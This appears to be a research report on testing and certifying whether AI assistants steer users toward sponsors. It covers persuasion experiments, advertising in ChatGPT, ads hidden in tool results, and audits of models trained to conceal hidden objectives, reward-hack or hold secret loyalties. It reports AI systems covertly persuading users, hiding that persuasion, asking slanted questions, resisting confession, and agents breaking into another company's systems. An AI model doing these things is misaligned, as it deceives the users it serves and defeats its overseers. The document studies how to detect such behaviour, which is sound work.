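Suppose the savings app steers 47% of users who leave their criteria open and 1% of those who ask for a comparison and the best rate. If 90% of the certifier's test requests are precise, it will measure a steering rate of 5.6%. But if 90% of real requests are vague, the app will steer 42.4% of its users. The certifier's estimate would then be too low by a factor of more than seven, even if it judged every answer correctly.

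Certifiers have a practical reason to build a test from precise requests, such as those about energy tariffs, because these are the easiest to check. But a user who states a precise criterion leaves the model less room to favour a sponsor, so such a test would mostly cover the cases where steering is least likely.

The reasoning setting can matter just as much. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsor's flight in almost none of the trials with reasoning on, so its overall average of 28% implies a rate of about 56% with reasoning off. A deployer could pass a test with reasoning on and later turn reasoning off to save money.

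Small changes in wording may matter less. Wu and colleagues tried three versions of the sponsorship instruction and found no significant difference in the average rate across models. Individual models could still have changed a lot, since increases in some could cancel out decreases in others.

Brundage and colleagues want certificates to name the model version and configuration. These results suggest that certificates should also name the reasoning setting, the judge and the source of the test requests. The best source would be a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed. The deployer would have to cooperate but must not choose the sample.

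### How people respond to a persuasive assistant

These experiments measured only what models recommend. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether users accept the advice. Its two preregistered experiments, run in January and February 2026, involved 2,012 eBook readers in the United States. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or an assistant running one of five leading models. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

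| Shopping method | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20%. Participants named the books they thought the system had promoted, and the detection score is their average share of correct answers, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. Only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias when the assistant tried to persuade them, and 14.6% when it also hid the attempt.

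The comparison between 61.2% and 22.4% overstates the danger of chat itself. An assistant that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally did not do significantly better than the search page. The large increase came when the assistant was told to persuade, an instruction that a certifier could find by reading the system prompt.

Labels did not significantly reduce the effect, even though participants also received a warning that the assistant would promote some books. Cain and colleagues had found that disclosing an adviser's conflict can make the advice more biased. In this experiment, the labels left the models' sales tactics largely unchanged, and participants seem not to have discounted the advice enough.

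The models persuaded people mainly by underselling the alternatives. They attached doubts and warnings to unsponsored books or described them flatly, and these two tactics were the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice. Outright false claims were rare, so a fact-checker would have missed most of the bias. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average, a difference that almost disappeared when the models weren't told to persuade. A certifier could easily measure this difference, but a deployer that knew about the check could ask for descriptions of equal length, and telling the models to hide the persuasion already cut the difference to 29 words.

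The experiment is much clearer evidence that assistants steered participants than that the steering harmed them. Participants could swap their book for $1, and 30% to 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive assistant. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. Sponsored advice about savings could be more harmful, because a bank may pay commission on an account that would not sell otherwise.

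The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people. In the flight experiment, by contrast, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast were 55 points apart. The likely reason is that Salvi and colleagues explicitly told the models to persuade, while Wu and colleagues left them some discretion. If so, choosing a more loyal model protects users from a deployer's mild suggestions but not from its explicit orders.

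### One audit number, worked through

A company's board or a regulator may want a single figure for how much an assistant steers its users. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) offers a tool that calculates one for travel assistants. The calculation is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays the assistant of an online travel agency and is told to maximise the agency's commission. It recommends a package of flights and a hotel in a message to a simulated traveller. The tool also prepares a plain message about the same package, stating only the price, the commission rate and any extras. A second language model reads each message on the traveller's behalf and scores how well the package seems to fit (*f*), how trustworthy the message seems (*t*), and how risky (*r*) and urgent (*g*) the purchase feels.

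A fixed formula then decides whether the traveller accepts. If *u* is what the package is worth to the traveller, *p* its price, *b* the traveller's budget and *τ* the gain the traveller requires as a share of that budget, the traveller accepts when:

$$(u-p) + b\,(0.03f + 0.015t - 0.025r + 0.01g) \ge \tau b$$

The message can shift the decision by at most 5% of the budget in either direction. A separate rule rejects any package that costs far more than it is worth to the traveller.

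For example, a traveller with a $2,000 budget might require a gain of 5%, or $100, before accepting an offer. The package is worth $1,860 to them and costs $1,800, a gain of $60. If the plain message scores 0.9 for trust and zero for everything else, it adds $27, for a total of $87, and the traveller declines. If the sales message scores the same for trust but 0.6 for fit, it adds $63, for a total of $123. The traveller then accepts, although the package and its price haven't changed.

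Liu ran this comparison on 143 pairs of messages, with these results:

| | Accepts after the plain message | Declines after the plain message |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts after the sales message | 69 | 12 |
| Declines after the sales message | 1 | 61 |

The sales message won 12 acceptances and lost one, so the steering effect is (12 − 1)/143, or 7.69 percentage points. The 130 pairs in which the decision stayed the same cannot show which message was more persuasive. The significance test therefore uses only the 13 changed decisions. If the sales message made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 1, in either direction, is:

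$$p = 2 \times \frac{13 + 1}{2^{13}} = \frac{28}{8192} \approx 0.003$$

This is strong evidence that the two messages affect this simulated traveller differently, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the commission. The sales message differs from the plain one in length, tone and whether it must state the commission rate, so an enthusiastic but loyal assistant might also have won more acceptances. A cleaner paired test would compare messages from the same assistant with and without the instruction to maximise commission. Liu's tool includes a prompt to maximise the traveller's welfare instead, but the reported comparison does not use it.

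The simulated traveller also affects the result. When Liu replaced the model that reads the messages with Llama-3.1-8B, the effect fell to 3.5 points, based on five changed decisions that all went the same way. A larger sample of 270 pairs gave a statistically significant effect of 2.96 points. Liu chose the weights in the formula without calibrating them to real buyers, so nobody knows whether either figure is close to the effect on human travellers.

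The test also covers only packages close to the traveller's threshold, where a message could change the decision. If one in five real conversations were that close and messages had no effect on the rest, 7.69 points would fall to about 1.5 points across all conversations. Liu suggests that a compliance report could quote "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That would mislead a board because it omits the restriction to close cases. It also describes the changes as extra recommendations, although both messages recommended the same package and only the simulated traveller's decision changed. The test therefore cannot detect an assistant that steers by choosing which package to recommend.

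Liu acknowledges most of these limits and reports another. The tool checks whether an assistant's messages are fit for testing, and this assistant failed because 55.9% of its messages contained refusals or hedging, above the limit of 20%. An assistant that refused and hedged less might have produced a larger effect. The count of 143 pairs also depends on how Liu matched the data, since a stricter method gives 409 pairs and a different effect size. A certifier should have to commit to such choices before seeing the results, as Salvi and colleagues did with their predictions.

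### The assistant's role and its developer's products

A model may favour one side without being told to. In So and Imas's experiment, the model's advice changed with the person it reported to. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, ask a similar question about shopping. According to Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, they vary the party for whom a shopping agent acts. In their full title, Wadi and Ma attribute a "sponsorship bias" to the assigned role. A certifier should therefore check how a system prompt describes the assistant's job, even if it never mentions a sponsor.

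AI developers have a conflict of interest when users ask their assistants which AI product to buy. DarkBench (2025), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, includes tests of whether they favour their developer's products. For *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026), Dubash and Friedler asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI companies for tasks such as coding and mathematics. On average, models placed their own developer's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores justified, equivalent to moving up one place in every fifth ranking. OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency. The bias is small, and benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of which product suits a user.

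Other tests do not find that models consistently favour their own developer. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to forecast whether language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied which company's name appeared in the question. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the company was Anthropic, its developer. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the company was Google. These are forecasts, not product recommendations, but they are evidence against assuming that every model favours its developer.

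A tester also has to separate loyalty to a developer from other preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between product descriptions. All five models preferred descriptions written by GPT-4, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. But it found no sign that models preferred their own text to that of other models. The paper's author sells a service that measures how AI systems describe brands, though anyone can recompute the numbers from public data. If the preference persists in newer models, a bank could gain an advantage by having a model write its product page. An incentive certificate would not reveal this advantage, because the bank would not have paid the deployer.

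Models can also favour familiar brands. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that they strongly preferred certain brands when products were otherwise identical, but that these brands no longer dominated when the products differed in quality. A tester who saw an assistant recommend a well-known sponsor could easily mistake this preference for steering. A paired test avoids this error, and so does assigning the sponsor at random, as Wu and colleagues did.

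### Questions that lead to the sponsor

An assistant can also steer users with the questions it asks before recommending anything. Li tested this with a GPT-6 model that wrote a question for a simulated shopper. A separate program recommended one of two products based on the answer, without knowing which product had a sponsor.

Suppose the sponsor's headphones are more comfortable, a rival's have better sound, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about sound, then comfort, answers "comfort", and the assistant recommends the sponsor's headphones. The recommendation follows from the answer, but the assistant never asked about sound, which would have favoured the rival.

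When Li explicitly told the model to ask such slanted questions, the share of sponsored recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. A judge model reviewed 20 of these conversations and rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answers, although it identified the questions as one-sided when it assessed them separately. A certifier that checks only whether the final advice fits the conversation would therefore pass this assistant. DALBAR warned about question wording in 2007, and the problem is worse when a model can write new questions for each user.

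A milder prompt told the model that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product but asked it to remain helpful. This changed none of the 40 recommendations. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model, simulated shoppers and very similar choices between two products. It doesn't contradict the flight experiment, because here the sponsorship instruction could influence only the question.

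### Whether a deployer gives the instruction

Li's two prompts suggest that a certifier could raise the pressure in steps and report where the advice starts to change, which would be more informative than a single steering rate. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) uses such a scale for customer service chatbots. Its prompts go from no sales goal to an open goal, then a hidden one, and finally a score of 100 points for each customer who makes the desired choice. *AgentDecept* (2026) similarly tells agents that they will earn a bonus if they achieve a sponsor's preferred outcome. A model that resisted everything short of a direct order would give users some protection from a careless deployer, and a developer could reasonably seek a certificate for that.

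A user would learn little about a particular app from the same certificate. Two savings apps that run the same easily influenced model would get the same susceptibility score, even if only one of them has a system prompt that favours Bank B.

View from the Wing rightly objects that the flight experiment was not evidence that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steer travellers in ordinary use. The same objection applies to the other experiments with sponsors. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft state that sponsored content should not influence their assistants' answers. The experiments cannot confirm or contradict these statements, because the researchers wrote the prompts themselves.

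## What outsiders can measure in assistants that carry advertising

Outsiders have to study assistants in ordinary use to find out what deployers do. They can count the advertisements, but they can rarely tell whether advertising changes the answers.

### How the main assistants earn from recommendations

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It then extended the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see ads, while subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business plans do not. Advertisers pay per view or per click. On 31 August, OpenAI reported advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence*.

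Qiu and Mei collected the companies' official descriptions of their assistants as of May 2026. The table combines these with Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), which covers Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and Google's AI Mode.

| Assistant | Commercial feature | What the company says or users see |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Advertisements | Labelled, below the answer |
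| Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | Google's search and shopping advertisements | In AI Overviews, above or below the answer and, in some countries, within it |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements | Below the answer, with a line linking them to the conversation |
| Amazon Rufus | Advertisements | Shown inside a shop that also earns from the sale |
| Meta AI | Shopping help; chats can personalise advertisements on Meta's other services | No disclosed paid placement in answers |
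| Perplexity | Purchases inside the assistant | Advertisers cannot pay to appear in product listings |
| Claude | None | No advertisements or unrequested product placements |

Google's Gemini app is separate from its AI search. In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for advertisements in the app, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). The app still had none in late March, but Google had not ruled them out, according to Search Engine Land.

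Labelled advertisements can still give a company an interest in what the answer contains. *Monetizing Intelligence* points out that Google uses both the question and the AI's answer to choose advertisements for AI Overviews. An answer that discusses savings accounts could attract banks' advertisements and might earn more than one that recommends paying off a credit card. An assistant without advertising avoids this conflict, although its developer may still want to sell subscriptions.

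### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's central promise is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It also says that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, that it labels advertisements and keeps them visually separate, and that advertisers never see users' conversations.

The promise covers only the influence of advertisements on answers. OpenAI still uses the conversation to choose which advertisements appear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, the company matches them to the conversation's topic and, depending on the country and the user's settings, to context from the user's wider use of ChatGPT.

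OpenAI described its advertising system in October 2026. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, runs auctions and places the advertisements. Letting this model read the conversation is compatible with the promise, as long as nothing passes back to the model that writes the answer.

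To verify that, an auditor would have to confirm that the model writing the answers never receives bids or sponsors' names, and that its training does not reward it for clicks on advertisements. The first check requires access to OpenAI's code, and the second requires access to its training records. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users without this access cannot check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product.

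OpenAI's descriptions of the auction also differ slightly. Its February announcement said that it would show the most relevant advertisement first. Its documentation for advertisers, as Qiu and Mei summarise it, describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance, in which the size of the bid also counts. In a simple auction of this kind, each advertisement's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. If Bank A bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and Bank B bids $5 with a relevance of 0.6, the scores are 2.4 and 3.0. Bank B wins, although it is less relevant, and pays the lowest price that would still match Bank A's score:

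$$\frac{3 \times 0.8}{0.6} = \$4.00$$

Such a result would not break the promise about answers, but a user might still take the advertisement for a recommendation, particularly if it comes first. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed it is testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. An advertisement for Bank B shown at that point could affect how the user reads the answer, even if the answer itself is unchanged.

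Commissions on purchases would be a separate interest. Qiu and Mei note that OpenAI has been building tools for buying products inside ChatGPT. If OpenAI earned a commission on those sales, the sentence about advertisements would not cover that interest, although OpenAI also says more broadly that answers are "independent and unbiased". A certifier would need to ask which of the two statements OpenAI wanted certified.

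In February, OpenAI kept advertisements away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance advertisements, and it had changed its rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). A certificate based on February's rules would have been out of date within months, including on finance, where steering could cost users the most.

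Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, it still has a conflict of interest. In *Advertise in ChatGPT*, OpenAI offers advertisers access to people as they "compare choices, and make decisions". CIPPIC, a Canadian policy clinic, describes the advertiser as a second customer whose needs may compete with the user's. In Lange's terms, OpenAI promises to neutralise this conflict rather than eliminate it.

### Who saw advertisements in ChatGPT

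*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees advertisements on the Free and Go plans. It draws on a study the three published in August with Ro Encarnación. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* gives the study's main figures.

The researchers used neighbourhood characteristics to create 91 simulated accounts representing people from different income and racial groups. They ran more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three advertisements per 100 conversations. Retailers and companies in the information sector placed about 57% of the advertisements.

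Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98, so a difference of $50,000 multiplies the odds by 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.36. If 3% of a poorer account's conversations carried an advertisement, about 1.1% would carry one for an account with $50,000 more income.

The study cannot explain this pattern. Advertisers may have targeted poorer users, the simulated accounts may have held different conversations, or the system may have valued the accounts differently. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

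The more useful finding for a loyalty certificate is that the advertisements were clearly separate from the answers. This supports OpenAI's promise about labels and layout, but it doesn't show that the answers were independent, because a model could favour an advertiser in its answer even when the advertisement appears separately below it.

Simulated accounts also miss some targeting. *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the news site 404 Media bought advertisements in ChatGPT in October 2026 and found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers. OpenAI matches these to users. An advertiser can target the matched users if there are at least 25,000 of them, but can only exclude them if there are fewer. OpenAI replied that being on a list does not by itself cause an advertisement to appear,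 and that advertisers cannot see who matched. A new test account would normally be on no company's list, so an auditor who used only such accounts would not see the advertisements that a bank targets at its existing customers.

Search-marketing firms have published much higher counts than the researchers did. They sell services to advertisers and choose their own prompts, so their figures are only rough pointers:

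- In June, Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reported advertisements in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses, and in 6.7% of responses about games.
- In August, the firm SE Ranking found them on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, based on 50,000 prompts, according to Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*.
- In September, they appeared in 47% of conversations about video games, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*.

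The two figures for games are compatible because one counts responses and the other counts whole conversations. If each response independently had a 6.7% chance of carrying an advertisement, a conversation with nine responses would have a 46% chance of containing at least one. OpenAI may also have shown more advertisements by September. A certificate that reports how often an assistant shows advertisements should state the unit and the date.

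### The missing answer without advertising

Outsiders can see what an assistant with commercial interests recommends, but rarely what it would recommend without them. In the experiments with sponsors, researchers could make this comparison by deleting a sentence from the system prompt, but nobody outside OpenAI can test how ChatGPT would answer the same question if the company had no advertising business.

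The main obstacle is finding conversations that differ only in whether advertising could have influenced them, rather than running enough tests. Suppose a study as large as the one by Friedler and her colleagues ran half of its 127,000 conversations without advertising, and about half of the answers named an advertiser. By the formula for paired tests, it could reliably detect an average shift as small as about 0.8 percentage points. For a single prompt, with about 190 conversations in each half, it could reliably detect only shifts of about 14 points or more.

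**Paid and free plans.** A tester can put the same questions to a Free account, which shows advertisements, and a Plus account, which does not. But the plans can also differ in model, reasoning time and usage limits, which *Monetizing Intelligence* treats as choices a company makes together with advertising. In the flight experiment, the reasoning setting alone appeared to change one model's advice greatly. A difference between the two accounts' answers could therefore have nothing to do with advertisers.

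OpenAI's February announcement offered a closer comparison, because free users could opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages. If both groups get the same model and settings, a tester could run matched accounts with and without advertisements, keeping both within the lower message limit. The tester would need to check that assumption, since a company that limits messages to save money might also save money in other ways.

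Comparing ChatGPT's answers from January 2026, before it carried advertisements, with those from March would attribute every change in between to advertising. It would also miss earlier changes. The marketing firm Seer Interactive noticed that brands' visibility in ChatGPT had been changing since 1 December, 46 days before OpenAI announced advertisements and 70 days before testing began. OpenAI might have been preparing for advertisers, but an ordinary model update could produce the same pattern, so *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* goes too far in calling this a "smoking gun".

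**Countries with and without advertising.** The gradual launch allows a better version of this comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose ChatGPT names large advertisers in 30% of answers in two countries. After advertising starts in one of them, the figure rises to 36% there and to 34% in the other. The estimated effect is:

$$(36-30)-(34-30) = 2 \text{ percentage points}$$

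The subtraction removes changes that affect both countries equally, but not local ones, such as a bank launching an advertising campaign and rewriting its web pages in the same month. Researchers also need answers from before the assistant began carrying advertisements, which they can't collect afterwards. OpenAI said in August that it would expand to more countries in 2026, so a certifier could begin recording answers in countries that have no advertisements yet.

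OpenAI included only some eligible users when it launched its first test of advertisements in ChatGPT, a spokesperson told AdExchanger for *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. If it selected them at random, the answers they received could be compared almost ideally with those the excluded users received, because both groups had the same country, plan and dates. Outsiders can't make that comparison themselves, but a certifier could require a deployer to keep a small random group of users free of advertisements and let the certifier question the assistant through accounts in both groups.

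Volunteers could donate their conversations along with the advertisements they saw. This would cover real questions and established accounts, including those of people on advertisers' lists. But volunteers may not be typical users, and nobody would know what answers they would have received without advertising. A match between an answer and an advertisement would also be easy to misread. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks about recipes and sees advertisements for meal kits. An answer that mentions meal kits would match the advertisement even if the assistant were perfectly loyal, because both respond to the same question.

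Users may also change what they tell an assistant that carries advertisements. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation once advertising arrived. An assistant with less information about its user may give worse advice without favouring anyone.

None of these comparisons would detect an influence that training has put into the model for everyone. If OpenAI had rewarded ChatGPT for answers that led to clicks on advertisements, the resulting preference could also affect subscribers, users who had opted out and people in countries without advertising. In the example with two countries, the 4-point rise that the method subtracts might be an effect of advertising. A result of zero would therefore support only the claim that showing advertisements to a user does not change that user's answers.

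Asking the assistant doesn't help either. When AdExchanger asked ChatGPT about its advertisements, OpenAI said that the reply was wrong.

No published study appears to have tested even the narrow claim. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues wrote in *Ads for Agents* (November 2026) that they knew of only one audit of advertising in a deployed chatbot. That study, by Friedler and her colleagues, measured who received advertisements and where they appeared. In its March progress report, OpenAI said that advertisements had no effect on "consumer trust metrics", but these measure what users believe about the answers and are weak evidence about the answers themselves.

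### Testing through the developer interface

Companies such as OpenAI let programmers send questions to their models through an application programming interface (API) instead of an app like ChatGPT. This makes it much easier to run thousands of tests. The API could also supply the missing comparison, answers from an assistant without advertising, since OpenAI says advertisements appear in the app's Free and Go plans. If the API gave the same answers as the app would give without advertising, a tester could attribute differences between the API's answers and the app's to advertising.

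OpenAI's API only partly matches ChatGPT in the sources it cites. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports on a paper that tested whether Google results or the API could stand in for ChatGPT's sources. Both matched the cited websites more often than the exact pages.

The API and the ChatGPT app can cite the same website but different pages, and the difference can matter. A comparison site might have one page that ranks every savings account and another that lists only banks paying it commission. If the API cites the first and the app cites the second, their citations match by website, but the app's users get advice from a list that leaves out banks that pay no commission. The reverse is also possible, so an audit through the API could make the app look better or worse than it is.

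The finding concerns citations, and two systems can recommend the same account after reading different pages, but a certifier can't assume that they do. A certifier who tests through the API should repeat a random sample of questions in the app, using ordinary user accounts, and report how often the recommendations agree. If they agree in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate is probably between about 89% and 98%. That range is too wide to support a claim about a steering effect of one or two percentage points, so the certifier would have to run the main test in the app or obtain technical proof that both routes use the same system.

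### Advertisements that reach the assistant through its tools

An advertiser can bypass the assistant's deployer by paying an outside service that the assistant uses. Assistants increasingly act as agents that call such services to search or compare prices. Many of these services use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a server lists its tools and returns results for the model to read. The company running the server can put paid items among those results. If the savings app used such a server to look up interest rates, the server's operator might earn a commission from Bank B without the app's owner knowing.

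Pouryousef and colleagues searched for this kind of advertising in November 2026. They contacted 332,130 server addresses, and 101,363 responded and listed their tools. They sent harmless queries to tools that only look things up, and searched the servers' descriptions and replies for signs of advertising, such as sponsored labels and links that earn the operator a commission. Language models checked the possible cases against a common set of definitions.

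Researchers found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that responded, and 226 servers returned advertisements to the test queries. Among 122,656 software packages that users can run on their own computers, 52 served advertisements. These are probably underestimates, since the researchers could not access servers that required a login, and each query could reveal only advertisements for its topic. They also counted every server equally, so if a few popular shopping servers carried advertisements, the share of users' requests affected could be much larger than 0.57%.

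The advertisements that they did find were poorly labelled:

| Property | Share of 6,499 advertisements |
|---|---|
| Carried an explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Named the advertiser | 30.0% |
| Stated the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Showed none of the five kinds of disclosure checked | 42.2% |
| Hid where the link led | 64.9% |

The missing labels can affect the advice as well as the user's understanding of it. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored", but an agent can't discount an advertisement it can't recognise. Even when the server provides a label, the model may leave it out of its answer. The study did not test whether this happens.

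Many of these advertisements may not have changed the ranking. Most of the ones the researchers could classify were commission links, which an operator can attach to results it would have shown anyway. The researchers classified 197 advertisements on nine servers as sponsored items, which operators can use to change what the agent receives and in what order.

The advertisements also depended on the question. Pouryousef and colleagues sent repeated queries to 171 tools and measured the overlap between the sets of advertisements, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Repeating the same query gave an average overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered it by 0.42. Changing what the user wanted within the same topic, for example from information to a purchase, lowered it by 0.40. A certifier who asked only general questions about savings could miss the advertisements that appear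 when a user is ready to open an account.

OpenAI can promise that its own advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but it may not know who pays the operator of an outside tool. A smaller deployer is in the same position and may find the problem harder to control at its source. There are 173 advertising networks that offer placements to agents or chatbots, but operators themselves inserted the advertisements on about half of the 226 servers, so an agreement among the networks would miss many of those servers.

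Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results include a standard note for each paid item, listing the advertiser, the commercial relationship, the reason for showing the item and the link's destination. The app could then display the note regardless of what the model wrote. A dishonest operator could leave the note out, but software could compare each note with the commission codes in the links. Until such a standard exists, a certificate for the savings app would have to list every outside tool the app may call, and the certifier would have to examine what those tools return as well as what the assistant recommends.

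## Inspecting the model and proving which version is running

A deployer that wants a certificate can let the certifier inspect its assistant's system prompt, training data and weights as well as its answers. Outside evaluators have often had much less access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of the evaluation organisation METR had only Anthropic's own report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed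 or redacted the review but did neither, and METR expects different terms in future.

### What each level of access adds

| What the auditor sees | What it could reveal in the savings app | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | A shift towards Bank B in the conversations tested | The cause of the shift, and any shift in other conversations |
| System prompt | An instruction to favour Bank B, or a line about whom the assistant reports to | A preference that training produced |
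| Training data and reward signals | Examples that praise Bank B, or a reward for opening accounts there | Side effects of training that nobody intended, and data the company withholds |
| Weights | Internal activity linked to Bank B, and what happens when the auditor suppresses it | Anything the auditor cannot interpret |

Each level also improves the tests. An auditor who has the system prompt can delete the sentence about Bank B and run a true paired test. An auditor with a copy of the weights can run tests in private, so the deployer can't learn the questions and prepare for them, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did.

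The value of inspecting a model's internals depends on the question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* compares simulated auditors on three tasks. In the first, the auditors estimated the average gap between a model's predictions for two groups. Collecting more answers from the model improved their estimates much more than access to its internal activity did. A steering rate is also an average difference between answers, so the same probably holds for estimating it.

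In the second task, a company sometimes gave the auditor the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, with an average score of 0.5. Access to internal activity raised the average to about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. The models were tiny, with five inputs each, so the exact figures mean little for an AI assistant. But a certifier who suspects a deployer of doctoring the answers will probably need access to more than the model's output.

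The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Detectors trained on 100 conversations with a view of one internal layer scored 0.92 on average, slightly better than the 0.90 for detectors trained on 3,000 conversations without one. However, the detectors with the most data and access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. Biased advice may also contain no lie, as in Salvi and colleagues' experiment on sponsored books.

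### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known experiment on finding a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it (reward hacking), and then to conceal that objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model with different levels of access.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* adds that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only message the model through its API did not.

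Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that one successful method used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into components that people can label. An auditor can look for components that are active when the model behaves oddly and use them to guess its objective. Asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

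The experiment is good evidence that auditors can find a concealed objective, but weaker evidence about which access they need. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a 25% chance that it was the team with the least access. The result also can't show how much the weights and the training data each helped.

Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits missed a narrow loyalty trained into a model unless the auditor knew whom it favoured, but checking the training data did reveal it. A certifier of the savings app should therefore ask for a list of every bank that pays the deployer before testing anything.

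### Hidden behaviours in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this kind of audit on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, promoting itself or opposing AI regulation. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of training it in with two ways of training the model not to confess.

An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

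| What the agent could do besides chatting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Read conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Write the openings of many answers for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

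In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chatting.

The best tools did not require access to the weights. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat. This appears to conflict with the result from Marks and colleagues, but the agent may have used the internal tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to turn relevant evidence into the right guess.

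A certifier using the public savings app could not reproduce the best tools either, because those tools require sending the model raw text or writing the start of its answers, and a consumer app normally allows neither. "Black-box" access in *AuditBench* is therefore considerably broader than the access a user has.

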